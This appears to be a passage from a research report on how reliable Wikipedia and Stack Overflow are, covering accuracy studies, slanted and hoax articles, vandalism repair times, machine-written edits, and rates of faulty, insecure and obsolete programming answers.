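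For *Quality of information sources about mental disorders*, Reavley, Mackinnon and colleagues (2012) chose ten questions about depression and schizophrenia, such as the link between cannabis and psychosis, looking for subjects that were controversial and changing quickly. They took the relevant text from 14 websites (including Wikipedia), Encyclopædia Britannica and a psychiatry textbook, and removed anything that identified the source. Three psychologists rated the depression texts and three others rated the schizophrenia texts.

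Six psychologists, who didn't know which source they were reading, gave Wikipedia the highest average rating for accuracy on both depression and schizophrenia. The textbook covered schizophrenia more broadly, and Wikipedia was among the hardest sources to read. The psychologists used a five-point scale on which 3 meant "some errors" and 5 meant none, so the ratings rank the sources but don't measure how many statements were false. All six also worked at the same institution. Two years later, however, the junior doctors in Hasty's study found errors in Wikipedia's depression article.

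The Jefferson and Reavley results are compatible if most sources cover controversy badly. Wikipedia could cover it poorly by a cancer specialist's standards and still do better than the average health website.

### False facts and slanted selection in history and politics

History has more room for disagreement about what to include. In *Can History be Open Source?* (2006), Roy Rosenzweig found few factual errors in Wikipedia's biographies but was more critical of its coverage. Wikipedia's overview of American history from 1918 to 1945 left out the Red Scare, the Ku Klux Klan and women's suffrage. Biographies did better, perhaps because a life has a more obvious outline than an era. A historian of Japan at Middlebury College judged in Communications of the ACM that Wikipedia's reliability on history fell with distance from popular American topics. That is one specialist's impression, although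 it fits the high rate at which Semnani and colleagues' AI system flagged history facts as contradicted.

The large study of American election articles in Mesgari and colleagues' review found the same difference between factual accuracy and completeness. Omissions become slant when they favour one side. An article can be slanted without containing a false sentence, because its writers can mislead through their choice of facts, the space they give each one and their wording.

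In *Do Experts or Crowd-Based Models Produce More Bias?* (2018), Shane Greenstein and Feng Zhu compared the wording of 3,918 pairs of articles on American politics from Wikipedia and Britannica. They counted phrases that members of Congress from one party use much more than members of the other. By this measure, Wikipedia leaned further towards the Democrats than Britannica, but heavily edited articles leaned less. The method doesn't measure whether an article is true. It also treats the midpoint between the two parties as neutral, which is questionable when one party is closer to the evidence.

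The accuracy of Wikipedia's articles on the Holocaust in Poland is disputed. In *Wikipedia's Intentional Distortion of the History of the Holocaust* (2023), the historians Jan Grabowski and Shira Klein examined 25 articles and nearly 300 pages where editors argue about content and conduct. They concluded that a group of committed editors had played down Polish antisemitism and exaggerated both Polish efforts to save Jews and Jewish collaboration with the Nazis.

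Some of the errors on this subject were falsehoods. For about 15 years, the English Wikipedia article on the Warsaw concentration camp claimed that the Germans had killed some 200,000 people, mostly Poles, in gas chambers there. The camp was real, but the gas chambers and the death toll came from a conspiracy theory. Much of Grabowski and Klein's case, though, concerns emphasis and the choice of sources. An article can describe many true cases of Poles hiding Jews, give one line to Poles who betrayed them, and still pass a check of each individual fact.

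Piotr Konieczny, a sociologist and one of the editors Grabowski and Klein criticized, rejected their account, arguing that the essay contained errors and relied on claims from a banned Wikipedia user. Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee, a panel of elected volunteers, opened a case on its own initiative and in May 2023 barred some editors from the topic. The committee rules only on editors' conduct, so the historical argument remained unresolved. Grabowski and Klein's evidence is detailed and shows that a small group can skew a subject for years. But they chose articles where they expected distortion, so their work can't establish how common this is.

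### Other language editions

Most accuracy studies cover the English Wikipedia, which has far more editors than any other edition. The McGill Office for Science and Society describes a comparison of articles on diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, in 19 languages. The English and German articles were rated "fair" and most of the others "poor". Each edition also sets its own rules, so editors of other editions may cite sources that English Wikipedia editors have rejected as untrustworthy.

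In a small Wikipedia edition, a few people can control what everyone else writes. A 2021 assessment for the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that hosts Wikipedia, found that a group of administrators had held power over the Croatian edition for about a decade. They used it to promote a nationalist account of history, including a softened picture of the Ustasha, the fascist movement that ruled Croatia during the Second World War. Editors who objected risked being blocked. Wikipedia normally relies on other editors to correct bias, but this fails when the biased editors decide who may edit.

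Scots Wikipedia failed for a different reason. In 2020 a Reddit user pointed out that an American teenager who didn't speak Scots had written many thousands of its articles, apparently in good faith, often by putting English text into imitation Scots. The facts may often have been right, since they came from English articles, but the language was wrong. Training on these articles might do little harm to a model's factual accuracy, but it would make the model's Scots worse.

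On the Chinese Wikipedia, an editor known as Zhemao spent years inventing episodes of medieval Russian history across more than 200 linked articles. One described a vast silver mine that never existed. A novelist looking for material noticed the problem in 2022, when he couldn't trace the story in Russian sources. Even a large edition can keep false articles for years when few of its readers can check the subject. The articles also supported one another, so a search for contradictions between pages might have missed the fabrications.

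Machine translation has made it easier to fill a small Wikipedia edition with text that its writers can't read. In *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (2025), Jacob Judah of MIT Technology Review reported that volunteers working on four African-language editions estimated that 40% to 60% of the articles were uncorrected machine translations. The volunteers didn't base their estimates on a random sample. In the Greenlandic edition, the administrator Kenneth Wehr found that people who didn't speak the language had written almost everything, and he deleted most of it.

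The "doom spiral" in the title is a feedback loop. Wikipedia is one of the largest collections of online text in many small languages, so developers train translation systems on it. If people used earlier systems to produce much of that text, new systems learn the earlier systems' mistakes, and people then use the new systems to write more articles. The loop is plausible, but Judah's figures measure the amount of translated text, not how much worse it makes the next system.

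### What predicts reliability

Community-written text seems to be more reliable when its facts are easy to check, it has many informed readers, its subject changes slowly, and people have little motive to distort it. The evidence is much stronger for some of these conditions than for others. The four often occur together, as they do in basic pharmacology, so it is hard to tell which matters most.

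Researchers have measured the effect of changing information most directly. Hwang, Bourgeois and Seeger (2014) followed Wikipedia's drug articles after US regulators issued new safety warnings. Editors added the warning within two weeks in 41% of cases, but 36% of the articles still lacked it a year later. An accurate article can therefore become dangerously out of date within a day without being edited, and so can programming answers. But Wikipedia isn't always less current than its competitors on fast-moving topics. Reavley and colleagues chose such topics, and Wikipedia was still rated the most up to date on depression.

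There is also fairly good evidence that community-written text is more accurate on checkable facts, although it comes from comparing different studies. Accuracy was close to 100% for textbook facts about drugs and cancer, while reviewers disagreed about disputed treatments. Part of this difference may come from the reviewers, because experts can agree on an error more easily when the right answer is in a textbook. Checkable facts can also go unchecked, as shown by the many conflicting numbers in Semnani and colleagues' WikiCollide collection.

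The evidence that informed readers improve accuracy is only indirect. Greenstein and Zhu found less slant in heavily edited articles, but popular subjects attract both more edits and better sources, so the editing may not be the cause. Kräenbring and colleagues studied drug articles with between 1 and 2,066 edits each, and their accuracy was so uniformly high that the number of edits could hardly have predicted it. The failures in Scots and Greenlandic fit the idea that informed readers matter, but nobody has measured how many competent readers an edition needs.

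The idea that articles are less accurate when people have a motive to distort them is still mostly conjecture. The Croatian and Polish cases show that this can happen, but researchers chose them because something had gone wrong. Controversy also attracts people who want to protect articles from distortion. The McGill Office for Science and Society finds Wikipedia surprisingly good on pseudoscience, and gives part of the credit to an organized group of sceptics who edit those pages.

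## How Wikipedia's errors are found and removed

Programs and volunteers remove most obvious damage to Wikipedia within minutes. A small share of bad edits gets past them and stays for months or years, and these make up nearly all of those present at any given time.

### The checks on a new edit

If someone changes a scientist's year of birth from 1867 to 1876, the edit filter checks the change first. The filter is a set of rules that volunteers maintain. It compares an edit with known patterns of abuse before the software saves it, and can refuse the edit or warn the editor. Two swapped digits match no such pattern, so the software would probably save the change.

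Bots, which are programs that edit pages without human help, come next. Jacobi Carter wrote an early one, ClueBot, in 2007. According to The Verge's *This machine kills trolls*, ClueBot scored edits using rules about profanity, grammar and personal attacks. It also took into account that vandals often delete large amounts of text and that long-standing editors rarely vandalise. In its first two months it corrected more than 21,000 cases of vandalism. Rules like these work well against obscenities and blanked pages, but they would miss the altered birth year.

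In the first half of 2011, ClueBot's successor, ClueBot NG, stopped working four times, for days or weeks at a time. *When the Levee Breaks* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2013) used these breakdowns as a natural experiment. They weren't timed to suit the research, so a change in repair times while the bot was down was probably due to its absence. Reverts took almost twice as long. Editors reverted a smaller share of edits during the breakdowns but got to the rest later. Geiger concludes that people took over the bot's work and did it far more slowly. This suggests that the bot's main contribution was speed, at least for damage that people can recognise. The experiment can't show how many bad edits both the bot and the people missed.

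Volunteers also watch the feed of recent changes, many of them using tools such as Huggle and Twinkle that let them reject an edit easily. They see an edit soon after it appears, but they may know nothing about its subject. An editor who has the scientist's page on a watch list is more likely to know the right year, or at least to wonder why it changed. This works only if somebody is watching that page and checks the list.

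Priedhorsky and colleagues calculated that checking every edit once, at 280,000 edits a day and 30 seconds per edit, would take about 28,000 volunteers working five minutes a day. A volunteer can recognise nonsense in 30 seconds but would often need longer to look up a birth year.

The last check is a reader who notices the mistake and corrects it. Most readers never edit, so this check is less dependable than Wikipedia's popularity suggests. Priedhorsky and colleagues found essentially no correlation between how often people view an article and how often they edit it. In January 2006, a vandal deleted the whole text of the article "Message", and people opened the page about 120,000 times in the 35 hours before the text was restored. The article was a top Google result, but editors changed it only about once every 19 days.

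A repair can also be incomplete. In October 2005 a vandal replaced the introduction to the article on the actor Daniel Baldwin with a false claim that he was a college student and a frequent liar. Someone deleted the claim the next day but didn't restore the introduction, which stayed missing until February 2006.

### How many views damaged pages receive

Priedhorsky and colleagues estimated that 0.37% of Wikipedia page views showed damaged text. The damage came from about 2.1 million incidents, most of which did little harm. Editors repaired 42% of the incidents within about one view, but 11% lasted for more than 100 views and 0.75% for more than 1,000.

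The 188 million damaged views average about 90 per incident. Since 42% of incidents had about one view or none, a minority of incidents must account for most of the damaged views.

Repeated vandalism can expose many readers to damaged text even when editors repair it quickly. In October 2006, more than 10% of the about 3.1 million views of the article "Wiki" showed damaged text. Editors repaired most of the damage within minutes or hours, but vandals kept returning.

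These figures leave out damage that nobody reverted, which could include the altered birth year. Misinformation made up only about a fifth of the incidents the judges classified, and it is probably the type editors miss most often.

### How long hoaxes survive

New articles go through an additional check. Since November 2007, trusted volunteers called patrollers have looked at each one and either marked it as legitimate or tagged it as suspicious. They reach 80% of new articles within an hour and 95% within a day. If someone tags an article as a possible hoax, a falsehood deliberately presented as fact, editors discuss whether to delete it.

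*Disinformation on the Web* (Kumar, West and Leskovec, 2016) traced 21,218 hoax articles that English Wikipedia editors had tagged and then deleted, and measured how long each one lasted between patrol and tagging.

| Time since patrol | Share of discovered hoaxes tagged by then |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90% |
| 1 day | 92% |
| 1 week | 94% |
| 1 month | 96% |
| 1 year | About 99% |

Most detected hoaxes were caught during or just after patrol. A hoax that lasted through its first day had a 50% chance of lasting at least another month and an 18% chance of lasting at least another year. (The rounded figures, 8% lasting a day and 1% lasting a year, would give only 12.5%, so the unrounded share lasting a year was probably nearer 1.4%.) The chance of surviving another year kept rising with age because clumsy hoaxes disappear early, leaving the convincing ones and those on subjects that few people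 know.

Once a hoax has passed patrol, readers are slow to catch it. Among the 1,175 hoaxes that lasted at least a week, the median hoax got 3 views a day, close to the 3.5 for real articles created on the same days. Hoaxes with more daily views tended to disappear sooner, but the correlation was weak (−0.23). Kumar and colleagues also found that 24 hoaxes each received more than 10,000 views before anyone tagged them.

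Some hoaxes fooled experienced editors too. An article on the "Bicholim conflict", a war that never happened, held Wikipedia's "good article" status for about five years before it was exposed in 2012. "Jar'Edo Wens", an invented Aboriginal god, appeared as genuine in at least one non-fiction book before editors discovered the hoax in March 2015. Such a book can then look like independent support for the article it copied.

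The survival figures cover only the hoaxes that editors discovered, so they are too favourable. Of the 21,218 hoaxes, about 212, or 1%, lasted more than a year. If another 500 (an invented number) had been on Wikipedia for more than a year without being found, the share would be 712 out of 21,718, or 3.3%, about three times the published figure. Recent hoaxes also bias the figures in the same direction, because one created a month before the data ended could not have been counted as lasting a year.

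Kumar and colleagues trained a program to tell hoaxes from real articles, ran it on Wikipedia's edit history and found hoaxes that editors had missed.

False facts inside real articles are harder to study. Wikipedia had no tag for marking a single fact in a mostly correct article as a hoax, so Kumar and colleagues left these cases out. The best-known example is the biography of the journalist John Seigenthaler, which for months falsely linked him to the assassination of John F. Kennedy. The altered birth year is another example. New-article patrol would not catch it, and there are no comparable figures for how long such edits survive.

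### How many errors are present at once

A developer who copies Wikipedia gets its standing errors, meaning the errors present at that moment. Their number depends on how many new errors appear each day and how long they last:

standing errors = arrival rate × mean lifetime

If λ errors arrive in Wikipedia each day and each stays for W days on average, the average number present at any one time is λ × W. Over a long period of T days, λ × T errors arrive, and together they account for λ × T × W days of error. Dividing by T gives λ × W. This is called Little's law in queueing theory, and it also gives the average number of customers in a shop. It requires the arrival rate and lifetimes to have been roughly stable for long enough that the number of errors present is no longer growing.

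Suppose, using invented numbers, that Wikipedia receives 1,000 bad edits a day, and that editors repair 990 of them in ten minutes but take a year to find the other 10.

| | Quickly repaired | Long-lived |
|---|---|---|
| New bad edits per day | 990 | 10 |
| Lifetime of each | 10 minutes | 365 days |
| Calculation (a day has 1,440 minutes) | 990 × 10 ÷ 1,440 | 10 × 365 |
| Present at any moment | About 7 | 3,650 |

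The median repair time is ten minutes, and editors fix 99% of bad edits that quickly, but long-lived errors still make up 99.8% of the errors in a snapshot. A better bot that halved the repair time to five minutes would reduce the number of errors in the snapshot by between three and four, while finding the long-lived errors in six months instead of a year would reduce it by about 1,825.

Real repair times are just as uneven. For *Study of vandalism survival times* (2009), the mathematical sociologist Loren Cobb picked 100 English Wikipedia articles at random and looked for the most recent clear case of vandalism in each. He found none in 75 of them. Editors had repaired the vandalism in 23 of the other 25, with a median time of four minutes.

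Cobb published the individual times, which give a mean of about 7,440 minutes, or just over five days. One case that lasted 106 days accounts for 89% of the total, while the 16 fastest repairs took 53 minutes altogether. The mean leaves out the two cases that nobody had repaired. One of these, a subtle change from February 2007, had already lasted 839 days when Cobb found it, and including it raises the mean to about 40 days.

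Cobb fitted the repair times to a Pareto distribution, which can have such a long tail that its mean is infinite, and argued that only the median is informative. He is right that the median is a better guide to how soon a typical piece of vandalism will be fixed. But the number of errors in a snapshot depends on the mean, so a developer about to download Wikipedia needs the mean.

If Cobb's curve held indefinitely, the number of standing errors would never level off. The share of vandalism still present after time t would shrink in proportion to t^(−a), where Cobb estimates that a is between 0.25 and 0.40. If vandalism arrived at a constant rate, the total still present would grow in proportion to T^(1−a), where T is the age of the site. Doubling the site's age would therefore multiply the standing errors by 1.5 to 1.7. But 25 cases are far too few to establish the shape of the curve's tail,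 and a large clean-up could remove many old errors at once.

The hoax data lead to a similar conclusion with a much larger sample. Patrollers caught 90% of the hoaxes within an hour, but the mean lifetime was at least 4.7 days, even using the shortest lifetime that fits each row of the table of tagging times. The total number of errors on Wikipedia can't be calculated this way, because the arrival rate and lifetime of undiscovered errors are unknown. Error rates measured by checking articles directly are a better guide.

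### Machine-written text

AI could increase the number of uncorrected errors by producing more bad edits or by making each one harder to notice. Sage Ross, the chief technology officer of Wiki Education, is concerned about both. In Wiki Education's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026), he explains that editors used to judge newcomers partly by whether their writing was coherent and showed familiarity with the subject. A chatbot can give anyone's text those qualities, and can easily write promotional material in a neutral, encyclopedic tone. Ross adds that chatbots quickly pick up new Wikipedia edits, so manipulators now target even obscure articles.

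Estimates of how much new text is machine-written depend on AI detectors. *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff, 2024) used two detectors, set to wrongly flag only 1% of articles written before the release of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. The detectors flagged more than 5% of newly created English articles. If the false alarm rate was also 1% for the new articles, at least 4% of them were machine-written, and more if they missed some.

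In 2025 Wiki Education used the AI-text detector Pangram to check the 3,078 articles created through its programmes since 2022. Pangram flagged 178 of them, or 5.8%. Some of the 3,078 were written before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so the share among later articles was higher. The figure for Wikipedia as a whole is similar, but this may be a coincidence because the detectors, periods and writers all differed.

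People can recognise machine-written text too, but less reliably than they may think. Wikipedia's WikiProject AI Cleanup guide, written by volunteers who look for such text, cites research in which heavy users of chatbots judged correctly about 90% of the time. The share of flagged articles that are machine-written can be much lower if most articles are written by humans. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 new articles, 50 are machine-written, and a reader judges 90% of each kind correctly. The reader flags 45 machine-written articles and 95 human ones, so about two-thirds of the flags are wrong.

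In 2025, Wikipedia's editors gave administrators the power to delete a machine-written article without the usual discussion, but only if it has clear signs of machine generation, such as a chatbot's message to its user left in the text. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles* quotes an editor's argument that Wikipedia must be able to delete bogus text as quickly as people can generate it.

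The English Wikipedia's March 2026 guideline bars editors from using language models to write articles. The aim is to keep a "purely human-written corpus", according to IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* (2026). Such a corpus would also help AI developers, who otherwise risk training models on the output of earlier ones. The rule is difficult to enforce because it covers fluent text that nobody suspects as well as crude pastes from a chatbot.

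In an October 2026 interview with IEEE Spectrum, Ellia Lebleu, a co-founder of WikiProject AI Cleanup, said that volunteers used to look mainly for stock phrases but now also examine edit histories and check whether the citations support the text. The Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026) summarises the interview and the group's instructions in *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源*. A volunteer who finds a suspicious sentence opens its source, then looks at the same contributor's other recent additions. A high score from an AI detector is not enough to justify speedy deletion.

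One of the group's cases shows why this takes so long. A machine-written passage about the beetle *Estola albosignata* cited real German and French sources, but neither supported the passage, and the French one was about a different organism. A volunteer who checked only that the sources existed would have let the passage stand.

Machine-written errors also enter through translation. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding Hallucinations to Wikipedia Articles* reports that an organisation called OKA pays contractors to translate articles using chatbots. OKA told its translators not to change an article's content without checking the chatbot's suggestions. Errors got through anyway, so requiring human review may achieve little if the reviewers are under pressure to work fast.

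A person can write an article carefully and still cite machine-written sources. LaLIST's *Sites d’infos générés par IA* (November 2026) reported that Wikipedia had found more than 30,000 references to 2,187 French-language news sites that the French technology publication Next had identified as largely AI-generated. An editor who checks an article against its sources may therefore be checking it against machine-written text. The count doesn't show how many of the cited claims are false.

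### Fewer readers and editors

Wikipedia's readership is falling, although estimates of the decline vary. Human page views were 8% lower between March and August 2025 than in the same months of 2024, according to Computing's *Wikipedia reports traffic drop, blames AI search and social media*. Data from the analytics company Similarweb, quoted in a 2026 essay in Wikipedia's volunteer-written newspaper, The Signpost, show that monthly visits fell 23% between 2022 and 2025. The larger figure covers three years rather than one and counts visits rather than page views.

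Counting human readers has also become harder because some programs that collect text for AI companies now imitate people. In May 2025, such programs produced what first looked like a surge of readers from Brazil. Pew Research Center (2026) tries to exclude such traffic by dropping any page where phones account for less than 5% or more than 95% of views. If some bots still pass as people, the published number of human readers is too high.

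AI is probably responsible for part of the decline. A University of Washington study, described by Southern (2026) in *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic*, found that Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries above its search results, reduced search referrals to Wikipedia by about 5%. Google disputes the study's choice of measure. The essay in The Signpost puts more weight on a change in habits, since younger people scroll through short pieces and are less likely to search for an encyclopedia article. The Wikimedia Foundation (2026) expects the decline to last and calls it "a structural shift".

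404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors* reports that the Wikimedia Foundation worries fewer visitors will mean fewer new volunteers. Priedhorsky and colleagues found that the most active 0.1% of editors, about 4,200 people, had written 44% of the words that Wikipedia's readers saw. Losing casual readers has little immediate effect on this group, but it may leave fewer people to replace those who stop editing.

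Wikipedia's editor numbers started to fall long before chatbots, and the system that removes bad edits may be part of the cause. Halfaker, Kittur and Riedl analysed 400,000 versions of Wikipedia pages in *Don't bite the newbies* (2011) and warned that reverts protect quality but can harm the new editors whose work they undo. *Algorithmic bureaucracy as an explanation for Wikipedia's editor decline* (2013) recounts a later study in which Halfaker and other researchers argued that automated rejection had driven away many potential contributors. Faster reverts could therefore reduce obvious damage but leave fewer knowledgeable people to find subtle errors later.

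None of these reports measures whether AI or falling readership has changed how quickly editors correct errors. As a rough estimate, if readers found all the long-lived errors, at a rate proportional to their visits, 23% fewer visits would lengthen those errors' average lifetime by 30% (1 ÷ 0.77 = 1.30). By the standing-errors formula, the number of such errors would eventually rise by 30% too. The real effect is probably smaller, because a hoax's daily views only weakly predicted its survival.

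An increase in long-lived bad edits could matter just as much. In the invented example of 1,000 bad edits a day, doubling the number of long-lived ones from 10 to 20 would eventually double the errors in a snapshot, even though the median repair time would stay at ten minutes. Researchers would have to sample old text and check it against sources to detect this change, because reverts record only the errors that somebody has already found.

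## Wrong, insecure and outdated answers on question-and-answer sites

Users of question-and-answer sites can correct one another's answers but aren't required to. *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes a commenter who asked for an obsolete answer to be updated. Its author replied that he didn't have time and that the commenter was welcome to do it. Stack Overflow has about 36 million answers to maintain, according to *Stack Overflow Meets Replication* (Jallow and Bugiel, 2025).

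Answers on these sites can be wrong, insecure or outdated. Suppose a phone app won't connect to a server because it can't verify the server's certificate, a digital document that proves the server's identity. A wrong answer might use a function that doesn't exist, and the person who asked will find out within minutes. An insecure answer might make the app accept every certificate, which fixes the connection but also lets the app connect to a criminal's server posing as the real one. An answer that recommends a sound library becomes outdated if the library's developers later abandon it, which no reader could have known when the answer was posted.

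### Code that may fail

A programming interface, or API, is the set of functions that a library offers to other programs. Code can misuse an API and still appear to work, for example by opening a file and never closing it. Chuniversiteit's *Are code examples on an online Q&A forum reliable?* summarises a 2018 study by Tianyi Zhang and colleagues of such mistakes. They collected common usage patterns from more than 380,000 Java projects on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code, and checked 217,818 Stack Overflow posts for departures from those patterns. Their program flagged 31% of the posts. In a hand check of 400 posts, about three-quarters of the flags were correct, which suggests that about 23% of all the posts misused an API, not counting any misuse that the program missed.

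Even 23% is not the share of answers that don't work, because the flagged code might run well in a small test and crash only when a file is missing or a connection drops. People who post answers often leave out error handling to keep an example short, and expect readers to add it. A language model trained on thousands of these shortened examples could leave it out too, so the omission may matter more for a model than for a reader.

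Counting every rule violation as a fault gives a misleadingly high rate. One of the studies that Jallow and Bugiel re-examined ran a checking program on 336,643 JavaScript snippets from accepted answers and reported that every one broke at least one rule. About 83% of the violations concerned style, such as missing semicolons, and 6,303 of some 5.6 million, or 0.1%, were in the checker's category of possible errors. Jallow and Bugiel also found that 45.5% of the snippets had broken no rule and were counted because the checker failed to read them as JavaScript, which can easily happen with a fragment of a program.

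None of these researchers ran a random sample of answers to see how many worked. Stack Overflow's error rates are also a poor guide to general question-and-answer sites such as Quora. Programmers can test an answer by running the code, but someone who asks about back pain usually can't check the answer as easily, so a wrong one may draw fewer complaints. On the other hand, new software releases don't make answers about subjects such as medieval history outdated.

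### Code that works but is insecure

Estimates of how much Stack Overflow code is insecure range from about one snippet in 700 to nearly half. Fischer, Wang and colleagues (2019) reported the high figure in *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?*, a study of Java answers that use security libraries. They extracted 25,855 snippets, too many to read, and kept the 8,690 that had a near-duplicate elsewhere in the collection. They read each of these and checked it against a list of known mistakes, such as writing an encryption key directly into the program. Of the 1,429 answers with relevant code, 644 (45%) were insecure.

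The worst results were for SSL/TLS, the technology that encrypts web connections and checks who is at the other end. Of 505 answers, 355 (70%) were insecure. If each answer belongs to only one category, 289 of the other 924 (31%) were insecure. Many of the people asking about SSL/TLS had probably run into an error message, and switching off the security check makes the message disappear.

Selecting duplicated code may have raised these rates. Groups of insecure snippets had 3.8 members on average and groups of secure ones 3.0, so people seem to repeat insecure code more often, which would make it overrepresented in a sample of duplicates. Insecure answers also had higher average scores. Fischer and colleagues chose duplicates partly because readers view them more, so the sample may reflect what programmers encounter better than what the site contains.

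Some of the insecure answers may have been acceptable when posted and become obsolete later. The researchers counted any version of TLS before 1.1 as insecure, but a careful programmer might have used one years earlier. An answer recommending version 1.1 would have passed their test but would fail a current one, because the internet's standards body retired that version in 2021.

The low figure comes from *An Empirical Study of C++ Vulnerabilities in Crowd-Sourced Code Examples* (Verdi, Sami and colleagues, 2019), which reviewed 72,483 C++ snippets that programmers had reused in at least one GitHub project and found 99 vulnerable ones, or 0.14%. This is compatible with the 45% because Fischer and colleagues examined only code that calls security functions, while most C++ snippets have little to do with security. A rate like Verdi's helps estimate how much of a general code collection is dangerous,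 but a rate like Fischer's is more relevant to someone asking a chatbot how to encrypt a password.

Repairs can take years. Jallow and Bugiel describe a snippet from January 2013 that leaked memory and twice failed to close a file. Nobody had changed it by December 2018, and by July 2020 an edit had fixed the two file errors but not the memory leak. A fix also may not reach people who have already copied the code, as Jallow (2025) shows in *Impact of Knowledge-Sharing Platforms on Software Security and Academic Research*.

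Readers warn about security much more often than anyone visibly responds. Jallow and Bugiel used a language classifier to find comments relevant to security and counted about 3.1 million posts with at least one. Only 98,139 of those posts (3.1%) also had an edit with a message about security. The real repair rate must be higher, because editors left no message on about 69% of code edits, and not every comment about security reports a fault.

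### Six security studies repeated on newer data

Jallow and Bugiel also tested whether published findings about Stack Overflow remain true as its content changes. They reviewed 42 studies of insecure or faulty code on the site and repeated six of them with data from 2022 or 2023.

| What the study measured | Original result | With newer data |
|---|---|---|
| C and C++ snippets of at least five lines with a detected weakness | 1.6% (2018) | 3.2% (2022) |
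| Edited C, C++ and Android posts flagged by the program DICOS | 1.9% (2020) | 2.9% (2022) |
| Python questions with at least one insecure answer | 18.1% (2018) | 4.9% (2022) |
| JavaScript snippets that break no rule | None (2018) | 9 (2022) |
| Java encryption snippets, first set | 29% of 2,370 insecure (2016) | 9 snippets fixed by 2023 |
| Java encryption snippets, second set | 62% of 16,343 insecure (2018) | 8 labels changed by 2023 |

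Jallow and Bugiel concluded that four of the six results had changed significantly. Only the two on Java encryption were stable, which means hardly anyone had repaired the insecure code. In the first set, editors fixed 9 of 687 insecure snippets in seven years, or 1.3%. Jallow and Bugiel suggest that few users know enough about encryption to spot these mistakes. They couldn't measure whether newer encryption answers are any better, because the program that classified the original snippets was not available.

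In the other results, detected weaknesses became more common in C and C++ but less common in Python. Some of the Python numbers are hard to reconcile. The number of affected questions fell by about 70%, but the number of snippets open to code injection, in which an attacker makes a program run the attacker's own commands, rose from 2,319 to 5,734.

Changes in the measuring tools are part of the explanation. For C and C++, Jallow and Bugiel used a newer version of the checking program to see what researchers would find if they did the study later. The increase from 1.6% to 3.2% therefore reflects both any change in the code and any improvement in the checker.

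The DICOS result is even harder to interpret. DICOS compares the first and latest versions of a post and looks for changes that suggest a security fix. When Jallow and Bugiel ran it on the original 2020 data, it flagged 26,550 posts, although its developers had reported 12,458. On the 2022 data it flagged 30,343. By Jallow and Bugiel's counts, the share of posts flagged fell, because flagged posts rose by 14% while the number of C, C++ and Android posts rose by more than half.

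Hand checks add to the doubt. DICOS's developers had judged 91% of the flags in their test sample correct, while Jallow and Bugiel judged only 11% correct. At those rates, the flagged posts would include about 11,300 insecure ones in 2020 and 3,300 in 2022, although most of the 2020 posts should still be in the later data. Jallow and Bugiel attribute the difference to changes in the code on Stack Overflow, but 18 months of edits could hardly have had such a large effect. Differences between the two groups of judges, or between their copies of DICOS, seem a more likely cause.

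Anyone who cites a single rate for insecure code on Stack Overflow should therefore give the date of the data, the programming language, the kind of code sampled and the detection method. Jallow and Bugiel recommend measuring the site repeatedly and reporting trends, which would help only if researchers ran the same version of the same tool on every snapshot. In the abstract of the dissertation, Jallow reports that all six replications gave significantly different results, but the paper supports this for only four.

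### Obsolete answers

Stack Overflow had no general way to mark an answer as out of date when Zhang and colleagues studied the problem. To find such answers, they searched the comments in an August 2017 copy of the site for "deprecated", "outdated", "obsolete" and "out of date". They excluded cases where the same word appeared in the question or an answer, since the whole discussion might then be about obsolete software. This left 52,177 answers with their comments.

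The researchers checked a random sample of 669 matches and found that 167 were false alarms, so the search was 75% accurate. In one false alarm, a commenter had written that a program's result would be "obsolete" as soon as it arrived. The researchers then drew more cases until they had 669 confirmed obsolete answers to examine by hand.

Of the 52,177 answers, 58.4% were called obsolete within 24 hours of being posted. Zhang and colleagues conclude that more than half of the obsolete answers were probably obsolete from the start. In one case, a commenter pointed out within two minutes that an answer used an obsolete API, and the answerer corrected it.

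The 58.4% figure is uncertain because a quarter of the cases were false alarms. If all of those came on the first day, the share among truly obsolete answers would be 45%, and if none did, it would be 78%. The figure is also biased towards early complaints, because the person who asked and the other people answering are all reading the page on the first day. An answer that goes out of date six years later may mislead many visitors without any of them leaving a comment.

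Complaints usually didn't lead to a correction. Among the 669 confirmed cases, users updated the answer in 20.5% and posted a new answer to the same question in 6.3%. In the full set, 27.4% of answers were edited later, but this is only an upper limit on the share updated because it includes edits made for other reasons. Commenters supplied an updated solution in 44.8% of cases, so the right information was often on the page but not in the answer.

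The paper gives two average delays that are easy to confuse:

- 227 days is the average time from the complaint to the first later edit of any kind, in the full set.
- 118 days is the average time until someone responded to the complaint by updating the answer or adding a new one, in the confirmed cases.

Both averages leave out the answers that nobody changed. Only about a fifth of the obsolete answers had been updated by the time the researchers collected their data, so the four-month figure applies only to that minority.

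These percentages are all shares of answers that someone complained about, so they don't measure how much of Stack Overflow is obsolete. The site had about 23 million answers in 2017, and the 52,177 were 0.2% of the total, or 0.17% after removing false alarms. That is a minimum, since many obsolete answers must have drawn no complaint, or a complaint that was worded differently.

Dead links give some idea of how rarely readers report problems. In *Broken External Links on Stack Overflow*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2020) tested about 12 million links from a server in the United States, then retested the failures from Singapore. They counted the 14.2% that failed both tests as broken. Commenters had pointed out the problem on fewer than 2% of the affected posts, and authors or editors had removed the dead links from 5.8%. If readers were just as unlikely to report obsolete answers, the 0.17%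 would imply that roughly 10% of all answers were obsolete. The true share is probably lower, because code that fails is more annoying than a dead link and likely to prompt more complaints.

Zhang and colleagues also counted answers that refer to outdated internet standards, a measure that doesn't depend on complaints. These standards appear in numbered documents called RFCs, and a new RFC can formally replace an old one. Of 21,591 answers that mentioned an RFC, half referred to one that had been replaced, and users had updated only 5.7% of those answers. The researchers class obsolete answers about protocols as invalid, but this seems too strict. RFC 2616, one of their examples, describes a version of the web's basic protocol. The documents that replaced it left that version largely unchanged, so much of the advice in an answer that cites RFC 2616 may still be right.

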